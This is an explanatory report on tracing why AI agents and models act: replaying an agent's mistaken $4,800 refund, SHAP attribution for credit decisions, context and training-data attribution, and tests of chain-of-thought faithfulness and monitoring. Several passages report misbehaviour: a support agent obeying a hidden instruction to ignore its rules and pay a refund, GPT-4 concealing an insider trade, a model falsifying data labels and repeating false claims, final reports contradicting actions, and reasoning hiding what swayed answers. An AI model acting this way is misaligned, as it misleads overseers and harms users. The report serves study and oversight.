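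Their remedy is to ask for a ranking of steps by how many of the three specialists marked each one. When language models were asked several times, their rankings were much closer to the specialists' than chance, and combining models from different companies usually worked better still. According to In and colleagues, models had looked bad at failure attribution mainly because the benchmarks were flawed.

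That goes too far. A ranking's scores aren't comparable with the share of exact steps found, because a ranking earns partial credit for near misses. The specialists also only read the logs, so three votes for a step mean only that three people suspected it. Their disagreement does show that a model scoring 50% on Who&When wasn't necessarily wrong about the other half. An engineer would probably find several suspected steps, with reasons, more useful than a single answer, provided she can test them.

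### Why reading cannot settle the cause

Suppose that in the run before the $4,800 refund, the customer was angry, the order software gave the total without a unit, and the agent didn't check the refund policy. The log alone can't show which of these made a difference to the mistake, because it records only one run, in which all three happened.

Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help identify which step caused an outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked at thousands of runs from a security benchmark in which an attack had led an agent to act unsafely. In 84.9% of them, the attack arrived in a response from an online service rather than in a local file. That is about the share one would expect if the route made no difference, because the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response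 in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a range from 0.63 to 2.02, where 1 means no difference.

A step that looks bad also may not have caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an analysis of 150 traces that found agents often failed to check their work, but this was also common in successful runs.

Reading the steps of a run can still suggest a cause. Anyone who sees 4800 cents become $4,800 from one step to the next has good reason to suspect a missing unit, because the number stayed the same while the unit changed. But this remains a suspicion until someone supplies the unit and the mistake goes away.

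### Rerunning the refund

Counterfactual replay is the name for such a test. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes open-source software for it. For the kettle refund it would work like this:

1. Give the agent the recorded steps up to the one under suspicion, so that it starts from the same context.
2. Change one thing, such as the result that the order software returned.
3. Let the agent continue from there, with a stand-in for the payment software so that no money moves.
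4. Repeat this many times and count the wrong refunds.
5. Do the same without the change and compare the rates.

Shah's software can have the model choose again at a given step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation, or switch to another model from that step on.

Here are some invented results for the kettle, with 20 reruns in each row:

| Result from the order software | Wrong refunds |
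|---|---|
| `total: 4800`, as recorded | 18 of 20 |
| `total: 4800 US cents` | 1 of 20 |
| `total: 4800`, plus an irrelevant note | 17 of 20 |

The first row shows that the agent makes the original mistake nearly every time it is in this situation, so the mistake wasn't bad luck. The engineer couldn't have learned this from the trace. Stating the currency unit cuts the rate from 90% to 5%. These rates are rough because there were only 20 reruns, but their 95% intervals (70% to 97% and 1% to 24%) are so far apart that chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the counts had been 3 of 5 and 1 of 5, she couldn't have concluded anything.

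The third row is a placebo. Any change to a model's input can change its output, so a difference between the first two rows might come from the presence of extra words rather than their meaning. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that small changes in the wording of prompts altered results on the same tasks much more than plain reruns did.

#### Is the tool or the model to blame?

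Under the definition, the order software's result caused the wrong refund only if that result was an error. It came before the model's misreading, and correcting it prevents the refund. But if the tool's description says that all amounts are in cents, the software worked as described, and the first error is the model's misreading.

More reruns can narrow this down. Suppose the engineer does 20 reruns with another model, keeping the unlabelled total. If 2 refunds are wrong, the first model is unusually prone to this mistake. If 17 are wrong, the unlabelled total would probably mislead most models. Who should have prevented the mistake is a separate question, which depends on what the shop, the maker of the order software and the model's provider had each agreed to do. In either case, adding the unit takes a minute and protects the shop whichever model it uses.

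#### Letting the model choose again

Often there is no obvious thing to change. Shah's default test is then to have the same model choose again at each step of the run and count how often the outcome improves. In his example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. The payment call only carries out the decision made one step before, although it looks like the cause.

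When the model chooses again at an early step in this test, it also makes all the later choices again. Suppose the agent greets the customer and then decides on the refund, and the decision goes wrong in 30% of fresh attempts. If the engineer has the agent write a new greeting, it also makes a new decision, so 70% of the reruns turn out well and the greeting seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly improves the outcome, since after that step the run was bound to fail.

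The method would do poorly on the kettle refund. When the model rereads the total, 18 out of 20 refunds are still wrong, hardly better than the original, so no step stands out as the cause. Repeating a step can reveal a mistake the agent made by chance, but exposing one it makes every time requires changing what it reads.

So far, Shah has checked the software only on small artificial cases in which he planted the cause. These checks show that the calculations are right, but not how well the method works on long, messy runs.

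#### What else a replay can change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other experiments in which researchers edited the history that an agent sees. In one, models played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. Replacing 78 of the 80 rounds in the record with invented cooperative ones raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. In another, researchers took a false statement from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as their own reasoning. If this carries over to the kettle example, the agent was especially unlikely to recheck its own sentence "The order total is $4,800".

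Interactive debuggers let a developer stop a run at a saved point, edit a message or a plan, and resume the run. A system called DoVer automates this procedure. It forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, edits the suspect message or plan, and resumes the run to see whether that helps. A single success is weak evidence that the edit helped, though, because the run might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

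### Failures with several causes

Suppose the shop adds a second agent to approve refunds, so the $4,800 goes out only if the first agent misreads the total and the second misses the error. Say each goes wrong in 30% of fresh attempts. If the engineer keeps the approval as recorded and reruns only the first agent's step, the failure rate drops from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.7. Rerunning only the second agent's step also gives 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but rerunning both steps lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), a total effect of only 0.91.

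The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, avoids this double counting. Let *v* be the failure rate when certain steps stay as recorded and the model makes the others again. Then *v*(neither) = 0.09, *v*(first) = *v*(second) = 0.3 and *v*(both) = 1. The first agent's share is the average of what its recorded step adds when the second agent's step is new and when it is as recorded:

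½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The second agent's share is the same, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah tried this on an artificial three-step case with the same total. The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and close to zero for the third, which didn't. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of steps, so in long runs the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

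The engineer can't tell from equal shares what to repair. In this example, correcting either agent would have been enough. In another failure, two agents might each send a wrong total to the payment agent, which pays too much if either total is wrong. Correcting only one total would not prevent the overpayment, so no step counts as faulty under the definition at the start of this section.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the smallest sets of corrections that rescue a failed run. The program first tries correcting single messages, then pairs. To save time, it uses a map of which messages influenced which others to skip pairs that couldn't have combined to cause the failure. In 90 simulated cases, it found every correct set with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying everything. It also succeeded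 in all 24 cases with a small language model. Testing one message at a time missed every failure that needed two corrections.

The cases were simple, and the researchers supplied the corrected messages themselves. The program also needs a good map. When the researchers hid 10% of the map's links, the share of cases the program solved completely fell from 100% to 55%. Ordinary traces, like the one from the kettle refund, don't contain such a map.

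### Why the same run comes out differently

Comparing rates over many reruns takes care of randomness only if nothing else differs between the original run and the reruns. Several things can.

Operators can often turn off the random choice of tokens by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely one, but some current models don't accept the setting. Even at temperature 0, a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, each 4 is lost in rounding and the result is 1,000. If it adds the fours first, the result is 1,010. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change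 the order of the additions. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may change.

The outside world also changes between runs. If the engineer reruns the kettle case against the shop's live systems, the agent will find that the customer has already been refunded. She can have the software return the recorded results instead, but if the agent acts differently in the rerun, it may request something that isn't in the recording. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using artificial tools, and he treats real tools with lasting effects as out of scope.

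An agent's earlier actions can affect the outcome through the changes they leave in its environment. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They solved 58.9% when they started each bug from a clean copy of the program, but 36.5% when they had to work with the code left by their earlier fixes. Editing only the conversation would miss that kind of cause. It can also create an impossible situation, such as a conversation in which the agent refunded $48 when $4,800 has left the bank account.

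Finally, the vendor may have replaced the model since the original run. The rerun then tests a different agent.

#### Snapshots that were not quite complete

Saving the complete state of the system might solve most of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how hard that is. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script to remove the model's own randomness. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared what happened next with the original run.

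Hashes confirmed that the restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones. Yet the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The random number generator caused the difference. It takes its numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots didn't include how far along that sequence the live run had got. The restored runs started the sequence again from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved the position, all 24 restored runs matched the live one at both failure rates.

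Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. The final result of the task was also the same in every run, because the script tried again when a tool failed. It is unknown whether such differences would change what a real agent does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who publishes a replay result also report how often unedited reruns match the original. They found no such figure reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

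#### How repeatable are agents?

In the 4,700 reruns of financial agents mentioned earlier, repeatability ranged from 50% to 96%. When repeatability is near 96%, a different answer on a rerun is a sign that something has changed, but when it is near 50%, it is almost no evidence of a change.

An average can hide how much the result of a particular decision varies between reruns. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* ran 150 tasks ten times each and warns that an overall score can look stable even though a small set of tasks keeps changing between success and failure. If the disputed refund is one of those tasks, a single rerun could support either side. The engineer can find out only by rerunning that case many times. This is quick for a six-second refund, but testing every step of a 30-step run 20 times means 600 partial reruns, and some agents work for hours.

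Engineers can remove much of the variation. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replays exactly. On shared servers, the provider can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes the model slower. Customers can't make this change themselves.

Exact replay helps an auditor confirm that a recorded answer came from a given model and input, but it is less useful for finding a cause. Twenty exact replays of the kettle refund would all produce the same $4,800, whether the agent makes that mistake in 90% of such cases or in 1%. To estimate how often the mistake happens, the engineer has to rerun the case and let the random choices vary.

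## Which inputs and training data influenced an answer?

An engineer who suspects that a particular input affected the result can change it and rerun the case, as with the unlabelled total in the kettle refund. But often she doesn't know which input to suspect, because a loan application may have dozens of entries and an agent's context may have hundreds of sentences. She then needs a way to estimate how much each one contributed to the result. The best-known method comes from work on scoring systems, such as the models lenders use to predict whether an applicant will default.

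### Dividing a risk score

Suppose a credit model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, it predicts a default risk of 0.2 with neither known, 0.3 with income, 0.5 with debt and 0.8 with both. Together the two inputs raise the risk by 0.6. How much each adds depends on which becomes known first. The Shapley value, which the previous section used to divide a failure between two agents, averages over the possible orders:

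| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For a model with *d* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when input *i* is added to *S*.

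*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that this is the only way to split a prediction into shares that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction (here 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8), a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input adds more.

### What SHAP approximates

A credit model usually can't make a prediction with the debt field empty, so Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, fills it in with debts from other people's records, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. Ideally, these people would resemble the applicant in the known inputs, but averages over similar people are hard to estimate, so most versions of SHAP treat the inputs as independent. They may then combine an age of 20 with thirty years of employment and include the model's prediction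 for this impossible person in the average.

The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, tests a sample of these sets and estimates each input's share by fitting a weighted linear model to the results.

This can still be slow, because explaining one decision with 1,024 sets and 100 background people takes about 100,000 predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,000 credit cases took about 24 hours at those settings on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. That delay is acceptable for a refusal letter but too long for a card payment.

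Many credit and fraud models consist of decision trees, which can be explained with much faster algorithms, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle for them. On a set of fraud data, the standard SHAP software took three minutes with 100 background rows, while a newer algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) took 12 seconds with the full set of background rows. In one benchmark in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), explaining 64 predictions of a 32-tree model took about two milliseconds on a graphics processor. Another option is to train a second model to predict each input's share directly. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues did this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) to stay within the millisecond limits of live fraud detection.

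### Compared with whom?

The choice of background data can reverse an explanation. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to

φ*ᵢ* = *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − average of *xᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* is the weight the model gives to input *i* and *xᵢ* is the applicant's value. Suppose every extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by half a percentage point, and the applicant earns $40,000. If the background is all applicants, who earn $60,000 on average, her income adds 10 points to her risk. If it is first-time borrowers, who average $35,000, her income takes off 2.5 points. Both calculations are correct, but one makes her income a reason for the refusal and the other makes it a point in her favour.

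*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends comparing loan customers who have new accounts and no mortgage with others in a similar position. A comparison with average customers, many of whom are homeowners with older accounts, gives a new customer little to act on.

The answer also depends on which output the lender wants to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the most important input, and even the sign of its share, can differ between a model's predicted probability and the accept-or-reject decision based on it. In the two-input example, suppose the missing values come from one typical applicant and the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.6 or more. Neither input alone raises the risk to 0.6, so income and debt each get half the credit for the refusal, although debt has twice income's share of the risk. If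 the lender refuses at 0.4 instead, debt alone is enough and gets all the credit.

An explanation that lists "debt, then income" without naming the comparison group and the output is therefore incomplete.

### Objections to SHAP

#### Different reasons for the same refusal

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs of SHAP can too. In their example, a model confidently refuses a loan. One run of SHAP lists the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. A second run, with the same model and application, lists savings, checking account status and credit history. The difference comes from random sampling, mainly of the background data. The problem appeared across several datasets and types of model, even when the model was confident.

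Larger samples help, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Replacing the random sample with a few representative profiles also makes the runs agree more, but the answer they agree on can be far from the one the full data would give. For tree models, the fast algorithms can use all the background data, so a lender with such a model has little reason to sample. Other lenders could run SHAP several times and report only the reasons that recur.

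Retraining the model can also change the reasons, and on small datasets this generally had a larger effect than the sampling. It matters less to the applicant, because her loan refusal came from a single trained model.

#### Manipulation

A lender that wanted to hide its real reasons for refusing people could choose the comparison group that makes its refusals look best, or rerun SHAP until it gets presentable reasons. Many of the artificial people SHAP creates also look unlike any real applicant, so a lender could build a model that applies a harmless rule to odd combinations of traits and a discriminatory rule to real applications. SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless rule.

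An auditor with access to the model can defend against all three by choosing the background data herself and testing pairs of realistic applications that differ in one entry. The applicant can't do this, so the record of the decision should include the model's version, the background data and the random seed, so that someone independent can repeat the calculation for her.

#### Reasons that don't help anyone decide

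Some countries legally require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, and applicants may hope to learn from those reasons what to change. Shapley values are a poor guide to this because they are averages over several hypothetical situations, whereas an applicant starts from one, in which all the inputs are known. In the two-input example, debt's share is 0.4, but bringing the applicant's debt to the typical level would lower her risk by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. Income's share is 0.2, but a typical income would lower her risk by 0.3, to 0.5. If the lender refuses applicants whose risk is 0.4 or higher, bringing her debt to the typical level would get her the loan, but a typical income would not.

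A counterfactual explanation answers her question better. It gives a change that would have led to approval, such as "if your debt had been $6,000 lower". The lender can restrict the search to things she can change, which rules out her age. Shapley values are still useful for other purposes, such as helping a developer check whether a model relies on a field it shouldn't.

Shapley explanations don't seem to help people who review decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, cases with a risk score and either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, no kind made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. A bank that adds explanations as a safeguard could end up with reviewers who question the model less.

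### Removing passages from a prompt

Language models have far more inputs than credit models, but an engineer can treat each passage of the prompt as one input. The simplest method removes one passage at a time:

score of passage *i* = log *p*(answer | full context) − log *p*(answer | context without passage *i*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the answer it originally gave. To get log *p*, the software feeds that answer back in and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It doesn't have to generate and count new answers, which the replays of the kettle refund required. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.6 with the full context. If removing the paragraph on damaged goods lowers this to 0.06, the paragraph scores log(0.6 ÷ 0.06), or about 2.3. If removing a paragraph on gift cards lowers it only to 0.57, that paragraph scores about 0.05.

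This takes one pass through the model per passage and, as explained earlier, gives zero to interchangeable passages. ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduces both problems by removing random groups of passages:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random half or so of them, and compute the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
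4. Fit a linear model that predicts the (rescaled) probability from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

Some draws remove both of two interchangeable sentences, which lets the two sentences share the credit. The penalty works because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three sets of tasks, ContextCite with 32 passes matched or beat the alternatives its developers tried. When they planted an instruction to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

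#### Making it fast enough to run live

Thirty-two extra passes per answer is still a lot for a busy service. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up the one-at-a-time method. It reuses computation that the passes share, tests whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the important ones, and uses a smaller model from the same family. Together, these techniques can make the method over 300 times faster, so that scoring the context takes a thirtieth of the time the model took to write the answer.

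A different shortcut uses attention weights, which a language model already computes to determine how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. Simple averages of these weights are unreliable because only some of the model's hundreds of attention heads (the components that compute the weights) are informative. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed passages from a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. Their method can then score a new answer without any removals, and its results are about as good as those of methods that make many removals. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, showing which regions a model is using while it is still reasoning.

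These methods all require access to the model's probabilities or internals. A company that rents a model may get neither. To test whether a passage influenced an answer, it would have to rerun the same input without the passage and compare the answers.

#### What the model already knew

A passage with a low score may still be relevant. If the shop's policy contains a consumer rule that the model also learned in training, removing that paragraph may not change the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three models further on cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts the models hadn't been trained on. The further training changed how four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked the passages. When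 the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages the models had been trained on, the best method got 52% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful. That seems harsh, because the method was built to measure the effect of removing a paragraph, and if removing it makes no difference, a score near zero is correct. But a reviewer might read that score as "this paragraph doesn't support the decision" and throw out good evidence.

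#### Tracing an agent's action

In an agent, the context also includes earlier steps, tool results and stored memories. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal this history to the model one piece at a time and look for jumps in the probability of the action it took. They then remove sentences from the pieces that caused the biggest jumps. In their example, a customer asks where a late parcel is and the agent pays a refund. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. Every step worked, so a search for errors would have found nothing.

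The evidence is thin, as it comes from eight constructed cases. In about 94% of tests, the top-ranked sentence was one that five people had all marked as a likely cause. But these people had only read the logs, and the experts' disagreements over failed runs showed that reading logs is a weak way to establish a cause.

One action can also have several sources. In the kettle refund, the decision to pay came from the customer's request and the amount came from the order software. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the auditor to specify what to trace, such as the rule behind an action or the origin of a number in it. They wrote 1,396 such questions about recorded runs. Their system uses small open models in place of the agent's own model. In its main test, it identified the right source for 64.5% of the questions,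 compared with 60.4% for the best large model reading the whole log. The system finds where the basis for a decision appears in the record, which the researchers distinguish from what caused the decision inside the model.

### Citations the model writes itself

Many chatbots cite a source after each sentence. The model writes these citations as part of its answer, so they don't prove that the cited sources influenced it. The model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to support the answer.

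Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily such citations can be changed. They gave a model five passages and a question, took four consecutive words from its answer, added them to a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still among the five passages.

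The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Four words could move about that share of citations, but this doesn't prove that the original citations were wrong about what the model used. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), and larger ones may do better. Still, anyone who can edit a web page has an easy way to attract citations.

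Removing the cited passage is a better test. If the answer becomes much less likely, the model was probably using it.

### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, searches a model's training data for possible origins of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data anyone can download. For the largest of the three models it covers, this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

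1. Find the longest sequences in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A sequence can't run past the end of a sentence or start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the rarest. The software multiplies together how common each token is and keeps the sequences with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each sequence, chosen at random if there are more.
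4. Merge overlapping sequences, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer, and colour them by relevance.

Step 2 multiplies word frequencies, so sequences rank higher if they are long or contain rare words. For example, a sequence of three words that each make up a hundred-thousandth of all text (a product of 10⁻¹⁵) ranks above a sequence of five words that each make up a hundredth (10⁻¹⁰).

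Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the software builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the software looks up where that piece would fall in the list, because the entries just before and after that point share the longest opening with it. It needs one search for each starting point in the answer and can run them all at once.

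In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on ordinary processors with 40 terabytes of fast storage. A human expert rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The developers then adjusted the settings, using GPT-4o as the rater. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the top document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. These scores suggest that the documents are usually on a related topic but often not directly relevant.

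When OLMoTrace was published in July 2025, the public could use it on the institute's website, and its core code was open source. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and a user can open a web page from the training data that contains the same words. In another, a Tolkien-style story includes the line "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in fan fiction about hobbits.

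#### Why a match isn't a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't take the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. Thousands of pages give the date of the Space Needle in other words, so the model might have written the same sentence if the matching page had never existed. The search will also miss a document that taught the model a method of calculation if that document shares no rare phrase with the answer.

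The causal question is how the answer would have changed if a document had been missing from the training data. Influence functions estimate this without training the model again. To a first approximation, giving a training document *z* slightly more weight changes the log-probability of an answer in proportion to

∇*L*(answer)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇*L* lists how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. The result is positive if learning from *z* shifts the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. *H* is a matrix that describes how the loss on all the training data curves around the trained model's parameters, and it accounts for how the other documents counteract that shift.

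For a model with 32 billion parameters, *H* has about 10²¹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. They also need ∇*L* for every document they score, and computing it for all 3.2 billion documents would take roughly as much computation as training on them once. Liu and colleagues consider the method infeasible at this scale. An investigator could use OLMoTrace to find a few hundred candidates and compute influence only for those, but would miss influential documents that share no wording with the answer.

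Both methods require access to the training data. If the kettle shop rents a model from a company that keeps its data secret, only that company can search for documents in which an unlabelled total was in dollars. Publishing the data would let others search it, but Liu and colleagues point out that a tool like OLMoTrace also makes it easier to find any copyrighted text and personal information in the data.

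## Does the model's written reasoning show why it acted?

The kettle shop can't search its provider's training data, but its trace may contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or call a tool. Ren and colleagues call this text "a claim to test, not a record". Before requesting the refund, the model might have written, "The total is 4800. The customer returned the whole order, so I'll refund $4,800." Chain of thought is the most commonly recorded evidence of motive in the trading studies, probably because it is in plain language and seems to explain directly why the model acted.

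### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. Reasoning written before a tool call can therefore influence the call. If the shop asks the agent the next day why it refunded $4,800, the answer comes too late to have influenced the refund, and the model composes it from whatever records the software supplies. If those records don't include the original reasoning, the model has to infer its reasons from the same messages and tool results that an engineer could read.

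Explanations given afterwards can also be false. In one study that Ren and colleagues reviewed, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs GPT-4 traded on the information, and it usually concealed this when it explained the trade to its manager. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer case. The evaluator Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so far more often, in 36 of 100 runs. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them.

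Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a classifier that looked for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

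### How researchers test the reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more tokens provides, although the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice.

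Researchers look for the first problem with hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

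Researchers test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. In the kettle case, the engineer could change "$4,800" in the reasoning to "$48" and let the agent continue. If it still requested $4,800, the edited sentence wasn't controlling the payment. A request for $48 would show that the sentence mattered, but the engineer still wouldn't know why the model had originally written $4,800.

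Rewording the model's reasoning without changing its apparent meaning tests for hidden information. If the model then does worse at the task, the original wording carried information beyond that meaning.

Monitorability, a related property, is how accurately a monitor can predict something about an agent's behavior from what it sees. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the path from the model's computation to its text and the path from the text to a monitor as separate links, each with its own limits. Faithful reasoning would be no use to a monitor if it were written in an unreadable shorthand, but an incomplete account can still help a monitor if it contains a plan to cheat.

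### What the hint tests found

The best-known hint experiments are Anthropic's from 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence that reasoning is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

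A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and omit most details. Either way, an operator who stores only the answers loses most of this evidence.

Another study that Young cites gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a reviewer is more likely to read about a suspicious influence than about an ordinary one, such as the one that made the kettle refund go wrong.

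### Does a hard task force the model to show its work?

The hint tests mostly use questions that a model might answer without reasoning, so they could make written reasoning look less reliable than it is. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so when a problem takes more steps than that, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, and leaving out an essential step would spoil the answer.

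*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarises a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues as arguing that readable reasoning is an excellent tool for overseeing AI, but that developers have it by luck and could lose it. Also in 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested this kind of oversight on tasks that models couldn't do without reasoning, and monitors caught the models almost every time.

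OpenAI got a similar result with Astra. It told the model to secretly solve difficult math problems while doing a programming job. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work.

A model's written reasoning also helps when its actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. In OpenAI's standard tests, a second model, called a monitor, answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether it cheated on a programming task. Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions.

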